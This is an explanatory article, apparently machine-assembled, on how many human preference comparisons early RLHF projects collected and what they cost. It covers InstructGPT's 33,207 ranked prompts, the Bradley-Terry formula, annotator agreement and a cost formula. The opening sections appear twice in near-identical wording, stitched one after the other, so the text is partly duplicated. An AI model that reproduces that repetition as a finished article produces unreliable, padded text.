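# How much human preference data early RLHF used, and why it costs more as models improve

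## What is a preference comparison, and what makes up its cost?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks such as summarising a post or giving advice, where a reader can usually tell a good answer from a poor one but nobody can write a formula to do so. Annotators, the people paid to judge, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each choice is a preference comparison. Engineers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by predicting how much people would like it. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The RLHF Book notes that the method reached a wider public through ChatGPT.

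### The three steps, and where people work

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to make InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote demonstrations, which are examples of good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the resulting model produced several answers to each of many prompts, contractors ranked those answers from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the language model, now called the policy, answered more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

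People work in the first two steps, but the prompts in the last step carry no human labels. Some projects also avoid paying for demonstrations. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained its starting model on summaries that Reddit users had already written for their own posts. Ready-made comparisons are harder to find because they have to compare answers from the model being trained.

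That requirement also means people are still needed after the first round. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, so the scores become less trustworthy. To address this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy moved far from the original model, and in some runs they kept buying new labels during training.

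The reward model exists largely to save money, because reinforcement learning needs scores for a huge number of attempts and having people score them all would be too expensive. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for a reward model, which then scored two million answers in a training run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players using human choices between short video clips, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

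### From choices to scores

A comparison records a winner and nothing else, while the policy needs a number to maximise. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / (1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, which use the gap in points between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

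Training starts with the known winners and adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P(winner), which is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Once the average penalty over the dataset is low, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen.

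The formula assumes that when the gap between two answers is wide enough, people almost never choose the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues, however, assumed that 10% of responses were random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert objects more fundamentally that preferences shift over time, depend on how a question is framed, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that a single score can't capture. He still reports that almost everyone uses this formula to train on pairwise choices.

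### Why people compare and do not give marks

Ziegler and colleagues used comparisons rather than marks out of ten, even though two marks contain a comparison and also indicate something about the size of the gap. In early experiments, people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful.

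They had tried marks from 1 to 10, and their account of what went wrong is more telling than the short reason. Two good annotators would often use the scale differently, so the team had to rescale their marks before combining them. When most marks fell on 7 or 8, a careless worker could get past the quality filter with a simple strategy. Marks also drifted during training, as annotators adjusted to the changing answers in front of them. A choice between answers on the same screen needs no shared scale. (What Ziegler and colleagues call a comparison was in fact a choice of the best among four answers, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more of them.)

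Experiments outside RLHF mostly give similar results. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that scoring typically took people longer than comparing, often much longer. Converting scores into an order also typically produced more errors than asking for the order directly. The paper's explanation is that people don't compare two things by first scoring each. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), with only eight participants, found that comparisons were slightly faster than ratings, even with about twice as much text to read, and more consistent between raters.

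*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, for an equal number of judgements, comparisons give a smaller worst-case error than scores when they are sufficiently less noisy. Otherwise, scores can do better. None of these three studies had people judge long chatbot answers, so for RLHF I would put more weight on the trouble Ziegler and colleagues had with their own annotators.

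## What is a preference comparison, and what makes up its cost?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks such as summarising a post or giving advice, where a reader can usually tell a good answer from a poor one but nobody can write a formula that does the same. In a preference comparison, a paid annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers use thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting how well people would like them. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The method reached a wider public through ChatGPT, according to the RLHF Book.

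### The three steps, and where people work

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to make InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the resulting model produced several answers to each of many prompts, contractors ranked the answers to each prompt from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the language model, now called the policy, answered more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

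The first two steps require human work, but the prompts in the last step carry no human labels. Some projects also avoid paying for demonstrations. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their starting model on summaries that Reddit users had already written of their own posts. Comparisons are harder to find ready-made because the answers compared have to be similar to those the model in training produces.

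That requirement also means people have to label more answers after the first round. As the policy changes, its answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. To deal with this, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy moved away from the original model, and in some runs they kept buying new labels during training.

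The reward model exists largely to save money, because reinforcement learning needs judgments on a huge number of attempts and paying people to make them all would be too expensive. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on at most 60,000 human labels, and it then scored two million answers in a training run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human choices between short video clips to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

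### From choices to scores

A comparison records a winner, while the policy needs a number to maximise. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / (1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, A should win about 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same result because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

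Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives a high probability to the answers people chose in the dataset. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P(winner), which is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. After training, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen.

The formula implies that mistakes become extremely rare as the gap between two answers widens. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed a 10% chance of a random response, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert makes the more basic objection that preferences change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that a single score collapses into one. He nonetheless reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices with this model.

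### Why people compare and do not give marks

Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons over scores out of ten because people in early experiments found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions with an absolute number. Two scores contain a comparison and also some information about the size of the gap, but tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful.

They had tried marks from 1 to 10, and the details of what went wrong are more telling. Two good annotators would often use the scale differently, so the team had to rescale their marks. When most marks fell on 7 or 8, a careless worker could get past the quality filter with a simple strategy. Marks also drifted during training, as annotators adjusted to the changing answers in front of them. A choice between answers on the same screen needs no shared scale. (What Ziegler and colleagues call a comparison was in fact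 a choice of the best among four answers, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more of them.)

Experiments outside RLHF mostly point the same way. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that people typically took longer to score items than to compare them, and that converting the scores into an order typically produced more errors than asking for the order directly. The paper suggests this is because people don't compare two items by first scoring each one. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons were slightly faster than ratings, even with about twice as much text to read, and more consistent between raters, though it had only eight participants.

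However, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, for the same number of judgements, comparisons give a smaller worst-case error than scores only when they are sufficiently less noisy. None of these three studies dealt with long chatbot answers, so the trouble Ziegler and colleagues had with their own annotators is probably better evidence for RLHF.

### The price of one comparison

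Six quantities set the cost:

cost per usable comparison = (w × t × m + o) / (n × q)

The cost of a comparison is the cost of a task divided by the number of usable comparisons it produces. A task here is one screen of work, consisting of a prompt and the answers shown with it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In early projects |
|---|---|---|
| w | hourly pay | Christiano and colleagues reckoned with the US minimum wage |
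| t | hours per task | 3 to 5 seconds for a pair of video clips |
| m | annotators per item, where their answers merge into one label | Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for one |
| o | screening and review, in dollars per task | Ouyang and colleagues ran a screening test to select their contractors |
| n | comparisons obtained per task | 1 from a pair, 6 from a ranking of four answers |
| q | share of comparisons kept | Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that people could not compare |

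Christiano and colleagues used very cheap labels. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours of work, or about $36 at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That is 0.001 hours per label. With one annotator, one comparison per task, no screening costs and no discarded labels, the identity gives 7.25 × 0.001, or about 0.7 cents per comparison.

Text takes longer to read than a two-second clip takes to watch. Assume, purely for illustration, an annotator on $15 an hour who needs four minutes for a prompt and two answers. Add 20 cents per task for screening and review, and suppose that one comparison in five ends up in the bin. The cost is (15 × 4/60 × 1 + 0.20) / (1 × 0.8), which is $1.50, or about two hundred times the price of a judgement on a video clip. (When a language model does the judging, a practice called AI feedback, a charge for computing replaces w × t.)

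The easiest way to lower the cost per comparison is to increase n. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36. If ranking four answers takes eight minutes in the example above, the cost per comparison falls from $1.50 to about 46 cents. The real saving is smaller, because comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily and hold less information than the same number from different prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were separate data, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

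The cost of screening annotators and discarding data is easy to underestimate. Ziegler and colleagues reported only the labels they used, and warned that check questions and the discarded work of poor annotators could easily outweigh those labels in a short training run. Stiennon and colleagues paid new annotators to practise on a shared set of summaries, then kept giving them common questions, about 10–20% of each person's load, to see whose answers differed from the others'. Lambert writes that in a typical contract with a data vendor, much of the first batches is wasted while the buyer works out what to ask for.

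### Agreement, and what disagreement costs

The usual check on this kind of data is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators make the same choice. Annotators clicking at random would agree on 50% of pairs but only 25% of choices among four options, so rates from the two formats are not directly comparable. Stiennon and colleagues measured 72% agreement on pairs, while Ziegler and colleagues measured 38% and 46% on two four-way tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found about 73% for InstructGPT's training annotators.

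People often disagree even when they judge carefully. On the same four-way tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only about 61% of the time. Disagreement also follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If two people judge a pair independently and each has a 73% chance of picking A, they agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. If A and B have equal scores, the two people agree half the time, however carefully they read. High agreement doesn't prove that the judgments are good. On summaries, Ziegler and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, possibly because some of them used the same shortcut of checking mainly for copied text.

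One remedy is to raise m, the number of annotators who judge each pair. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that annotators choose it independently, all with the same probability. An agreement rate of 72% then implies that each annotator is right about 83% of the time and that a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. That majority should agree with a fourth annotator of the same skill on 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found a result close to this when they took the majority of three annotators, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. In the $1.50 example, using three annotators raises the cost to $4.00.

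The other remedy, which changes q, is to show each pair to two annotators and discard it if they disagree. In the example, each comparison kept then costs $2.20 / (0.8 × 0.72), or $3.82, at 72% agreement and $4.51 at 61%. This rule also discards close pairs more often than easy ones.

Stiennon and colleagues mostly used neither remedy. They usually bought one label per pair so they could cover more pairs, and filtering labels generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding workers with poorer agreement did not help either. On that evidence, a lab may do better to accept noisy labels and buy more of them. Disagreement then doesn't change the price of each comparison, but it increases the number needed, which the identity does not include.

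## What does InstructGPT's figure of 33,000 count?

The figure counts prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,207 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine answers to each. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, so there were far more than 33,000 comparisons.

OpenAI's own wording probably helped the mistake along. The blog post that announced the models, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes contractors who "rank several outputs", then later calls the result a set of comparisons "between two model outputs". The paper's appendix is clearer, because it gives every dataset size as a number of prompts:

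| Dataset | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | Human work on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, training | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | wrote one |
| Reward model, training | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | ranked 4 to 9 |
| Reward model, validation | 3,488 | 14,399 | 17,887 | ranked 4 to 9 |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | none |

The customers were people trying an earlier InstructGPT in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. They supplied 80% of the reward model's training prompts, so OpenAI didn't have to pay anyone to write those. Contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI needed the contractors' prompts at the start because users of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom typed instructions, and it had no instruction-following model to offer them yet.

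The validation prompts test whether the reward model can predict rankings it has not trained on. Contractors had to rank answers to these prompts too, so the project collected rankings for 51,094 prompts in all and kept 35% of them out of training.

The number of demonstrations also overstates how many pieces of writing there were. Contractors often wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a tweet followed by a few tweets and their labels. The team then made several training items from each instruction by sampling different sets of examples. Many demonstrations were also very short, with a median length of 18 tokens (words or parts of words) on prompts that contractors wrote and 39 on customers' prompts.

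The reward model scored 256,000 attempts at the 31,144 reinforcement-learning prompts, or about eight per prompt.

### From prompts to pairs

Ouyang and colleagues say only that the number of pairs is "an order of magnitude larger" than the number of prompts. The range of ranking lengths gives limits:

33,207 × 6 = 199,242 pairs, if every ranking had four answers

33,207 × 36 = 1,195,452 pairs, if every ranking had nine

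An exact factor of ten would mean about 332,000 pairs, the total if every prompt had five answers. If the six ranking lengths from four to nine were equally common, the average ranking would contain 19.3 pairs and the total would be about 642,000. The paper doesn't report how common each length was, so any single figure for InstructGPT's comparisons is a guess. Including the validation prompts raises the lower limit to about 307,000 and the upper limit to about 1.8 million.

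The true number could be lower than these figures because of ties. The team encouraged contractors on the labelling screen to tie answers of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs before training. A ranking of four answers with one tied pair therefore leaves five usable pairs instead of six. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), Nakano and colleagues instead kept their ties and trained the reward model to treat the two answers as equally likely to win.

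### How much a ranking contains

Even a correct count of pairs would overstate how much information the contractors gave the reward model. Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A single comparison carries at most one bit, so six comparisons on six unrelated prompts carry at most six.

Six comparisons from one ranking carry less, because some of them follow from the others. If a contractor puts A above B and B above C, nobody needs to ask about A and C. Six separate yes-or-no choices can come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but four answers have only 4! = 24 possible orders. The other 40 patterns are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and a ranking can't express them. So a ranking of four without ties carries at most log₂(24), or 4.6 bits. The gap widens as rankings get longer:

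| Answers ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Most information (bits) | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 12.3 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | 15.3 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 0.51 |

On this measure, the 33,207 training rankings hold at most 152,000 bits if each ranks four answers and 613,000 if each ranks nine. The higher figure is about half of what counting one bit per pair would give.

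These figures are upper limits, and real judgements fall well short of them. A choice carries a full bit only if nobody could have guessed it and the annotator never errs. Under the simple assumptions made earlier, a 72% agreement rate implied that an annotator picks the right answer 83% of the time. At that accuracy, one comparison carries about a third of a bit. Errors within a ranking also tend to occur together. A contractor who misreads the prompt can spoil all 36 pairs, whereas 36 contractors with 36 different prompts would be unlikely to all go wrong in the same way.

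Long rankings are still good value for money. Ranking nine answers instead of four yields about four times as much information, with only 2.25 times as many answers to read. The saving comes from the reading, since the sorting is no more efficient. Someone who sorts by comparing two answers at a time needs up to 5 comparisons to order four answers and up to 19 to order nine, so each comparison yields slightly under one bit in both cases.

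### Why shuffled pairs made the reward model overfit

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these overlapping pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. It fitted the answers in the training set too closely, so it predicted people's choices between new answers less accurately.

The reward model overfitted because it was trained on the same answers repeatedly. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the training run, so a single pass uses each answer in up to eight separate updates to the model. InstructGPT's reward model was very sensitive to repeated data and quickly overfitted whenever the team trained it for more than one pass.

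The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together. For a ranking of nine answers, the reward model processes each answer once and gives it a score. The training program then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate a penalty for each of the 36 pairs from the difference between its two scores, and averages the penalties. All 36 pairs contribute to the same adjustment of the model, so no answer appears again later in the pass. The team reports much better accuracy on the validation data. The method also needs less computing, because the model doesn't have to process the answers again for every pair.

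Each training step used 64 prompts, with up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs between them, so going through all 33,207 prompts took about 519 steps. The program averages the penalties within each prompt, so a ranking of nine responses has no more weight than a ranking of four, although it can hold four times the information. The prompt was therefore the basic unit of training, and 33,207 is a reasonable figure for the size of the dataset as long as it is described as a count of prompts, not comparisons.

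Instead of cutting a ranking into pairs, one can use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking of four answers as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. When all four answers have equal scores, the model gives each order a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 24. Treating the six pairs as independent would give 1 in 64, because that calculation also assigns probability to circular results (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which can't occur in a ranking.

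This apparent flaw in the pairwise method seems to do limited harm. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves a limit on the error of each method, assuming that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Researchers are still testing the choice in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) takes rankings of three to five items by a model that can interpret images, and trains one reward model on the whole rankings and another on all the implied pairs. It also includes a preliminary test of whether one ranking can replace several separate pairwise questions, which would help buyers of labels decide what to ask for.

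### Who did the ranking

About 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and rankings and carried out the main evaluations. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. OpenAI kept the group small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with contractors who worked full time, and the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room.

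The screening test mostly concerned sensitive material. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked answers that the researchers had also ranked, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. They used their judgement to make the final selection.

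It isn't clear that screening made the contractors more consistent. The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, while a separate group, hired through the same two companies without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group produced no training data, so the two groups may have judged different material. Consistency also wasn't the test's main purpose.

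Each ranking also required other labelling work. Contractors first rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the answers. The reward model learned only from the rankings, so OpenAI paid for some labelling time that produced information this step of training didn't use.

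Most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, "for cost reasons". Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a second label could have shown where contractors disagreed and where a single model was therefore unlikely to suit all of them.

OpenAI also generally told contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, though some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's and none had a doctorate. InstructGPT's rankings therefore came from educated generalists working on prompts they felt able to judge, and the cost of those rankings is a poor guide to what a lawyer's or a mathematician's judgement would cost.

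### What the labels cost

Ouyang and colleagues don't publish a price per label or an hourly rate. In the survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and the other two were neutral, but it is hard to infer from these answers how much they were paid.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) later put the human feedback behind InstructGPT at about 20,000 hours. Spread over 40 people, that is 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. The post doesn't divide the total among demonstrations, rankings and other work. If all of it had gone into the 51,094 rankings, each would have taken 23 minutes, so the average ranking presumably took less time than that.

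Pay is harder to determine. Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour* summarizes an NBC News report about the people who label data for OpenAI. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, similarly gives $15 as the starting rate, without benefits, and describes the work of a contractor named Savreux. Ouyang and colleagues thank an Alexej Savreux among their contractors, so the reports probably concern at least some of the same workforce. They do not establish what OpenAI paid for InstructGPT, because many of its contractors lived outside the United States and a supplier such as Scale AI would have added its own charge.

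At $15 an hour, 20,000 hours would cost $300,000 in wages. Dividing the whole amount among the rankings gives at most $5.87 per ranking, or 98 cents per pair if every ranking had four answers and 16 cents if every ranking had nine. This sixfold difference comes entirely from the number of answers ranked, so a price per comparison means little unless the seller or author also states that number.

### What the data bought

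Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

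Demonstrations account for part of this gain. A better test of the rankings compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and annotators preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. So the rankings and the reinforcement learning they made possible brought a large improvement over demonstrations alone.

The type of data mattered more than the amount. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Against the model trained only on demonstrations (fewer than 13,000 of them), the FLAN version won about 30% of the time and the T0 version about 27%. They did worse probably because the public collections lean towards tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

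The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as the 40 people who trained it, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to please its trainers. The team also divided the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Since contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, the reward models predicted a new contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor would have. All of these people came from the same two suppliers, however, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public's preferences.

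### Was it cheap beside pretraining?

Ouyang and colleagues write that collecting the data and running the training, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. They support this with compute figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a full day. Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

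The two InstructGPT runs together used 1.8% as much training compute as GPT-3, consistent with the "less than 2%" in OpenAI's blog posts. This percentage covers only compute for the final runs and excludes the contractors. The InstructGPT paper makes a claim about the cost of the data but gives no figure for it.

The claim is still very likely true as written, since $300,000 in wages would be small beside the cost of training a model of GPT-3's size. But it doesn't follow that the whole project cost 2% of pretraining, or that people cost less than computing within the project. If wages were $300,000, the computing for the two final training runs would have cost more than the contractors only if GPT-3's pretraining had cost more than about $17 million at the same prices.

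Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more work on alignment was better value than training larger models, at least for the kinds of task their customers had. They also thought it would be "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task it performs. They therefore gave some weight to early signs that InstructGPT could follow instructions about code and in languages other than English, both of which were rare in its training data.

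## How much human data did other early projects collect?

Published counts of human judgements rose from 700 for one simulated robot in 2017 to about 1.4 million for Meta's chatbot Llama 2 in 2023. These counts are not directly comparable, because one judgement could mean glancing at two video clips or carefully checking two long answers and their sources.

Most of the projects in the table below trained language models to summarise text or answer requests. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the preference data used to train an early assistant at Anthropic. In OpenAssistant, an open project, volunteers wrote and rated conversations for anyone to use.

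| Project | Task | Amount | One unit | Who judged | Time or work per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | simulated robots, Atari games | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per game | choice between two clips of 1 to 2 seconds | contractors, sometimes the researchers | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | continuing a story in a given style | 5,000 per style | choice of the best of four | freelancers through Scale AI | up to 160 tokens to read |
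| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | summaries | 60,000 per type of text | choice of the best of four | freelancers through Scale AI | up to 800 tokens to read |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | summaries | 64,832 | choice between two | contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | roughly two minutes or more |
| WebGPT, 2021 | answers with sources | 21,500 | choice between two, or a tie | contractors | up to seven steps |
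| InstructGPT, 2022 | following instructions | 33,207 | ranking of four to nine | about 40 contractors | under 23 minutes on average |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | conversation | about 162,000 | choice between two replies | workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | one choice per turn of a live chat |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | conversation | 461,292 | quality rating of a message | over 13,500 volunteers | one rating |
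| Llama 2, 2023 | conversation | about 1.4 million | choice between two replies | paid annotators | a choice and its strength |

The time per comparison for Stiennon and colleagues is an estimate, because they say only that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If it took two thousand hours, each comparison would have taken 1.9 minutes, and every further thousand hours would add 0.9 minutes.

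DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) is hard to fit into the table because it used two kinds of human judgement. Annotators chose between replies, and they also judged whether a single reply had broken a particular rule. Those rule judgements can't be converted directly into comparisons.

### One model or a whole project

The 2017 and 2019 figures are for single models. Christiano and colleagues used about 44,100 human judgements in total to train agents on eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They also taught agents three behaviours that had no ready-made score, and judged the clips for these themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgements, a two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800, and a driving agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

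The whole project therefore used about 47,000 judgements. Llama 2's total is about 30 times that, and about 250 times the figure for one Atari game.

Ziegler and colleagues likewise used 60,000 labels for each of two summarisation models, one for news articles and one for Reddit posts. Five annotators answered each of 5% of the queries, so if that rate held throughout, 60,000 labels covered about 50,000 different queries.

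Testing the finished models took many additional judgements. For each type of text, Ziegler and colleagues report eleven match-ups between summaries from different sources, with three people judging each of 1,024 articles. If they ran each match-up separately, testing took about 34,000 judgements per type of text, more than half as many as they used for training.

Stiennon and colleagues' public dataset is larger than the 64,832 comparisons they report, probably because it also contains the judgements they used to evaluate their models, including quality scores for summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Counting everything in the download will overstate the size of the training set.

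The team collected the 64,832 comparisons over several rounds. According to the paper's appendix, it trained its first reward model on 10,790 labels, then added more and trained again on 41,914, 47,145 and finally 64,709 (0.2% below the headline number). In 44% of these comparisons, one of the two summaries was written by the Reddit user who wrote the post.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected around 21,500 comparisons, but trained their final reward models on about 16,000 and kept 5,500 for evaluation. They had originally collected many of the comparisons to evaluate different versions of the model, and added them to the training set rather than waste them.

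Anthropic's total combines three batches:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, usually 16, as scored by an earlier reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In the harmlessness data, the chosen reply is the one the assistant should avoid, because annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two replies. Bai and colleagues collected the data this way to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but came to think this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They recommend that others have annotators choose the better reply.

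The projects also treated close comparisons differently. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the annotator chose the weakest available preference, so their annotators made more comparisons than the 162,000 counted. Christiano and colleagues kept pairs of clips that people marked as equally good, and Nakano and colleagues also kept ties.

### How much work went into one judgement

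Christiano and colleagues chose the length of their clips partly to save time. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the team tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. The reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a single frame, but less per frame.

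Reading the prompt also adds a fixed amount of work to each label. In Ziegler and colleagues' style task, an annotator read an excerpt of at most 64 tokens and four continuations of at most 24 tokens each. For summaries, an annotator read up to 500 tokens of source text and four summaries of up to 75 tokens each, which at the maximum lengths is five times as much reading per label.

Stiennon and colleagues collected only slightly more labels per model than Ziegler and colleagues, but asked annotators to do much more work on each. Before seeing the original post, annotators read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

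WebGPT had the most elaborate procedure. An annotator read the question and the first answer, rated the trustworthiness of its sources, and marked how well the evidence supported each claim. After doing the same for the second answer, the annotator compared the two on several criteria and gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required the full procedure in only 10% of tasks and just the overall verdict in the rest.

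WebGPT trained its reward model on the overall verdict alone and treated "much better" and "better" as the same rating. Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings too did not make it significantly more accurate. The extra steps were meant to make the verdict less noisy, so their cost is part of the cost of the 21,500 comparisons, even though the intermediate ratings went unused.

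Annotators in this project checked whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim. Nakano and colleagues thought that researching the facts independently would be difficult and subjective, so they did not require annotators to do it. The quotations the model had collected thus saved annotators some work.

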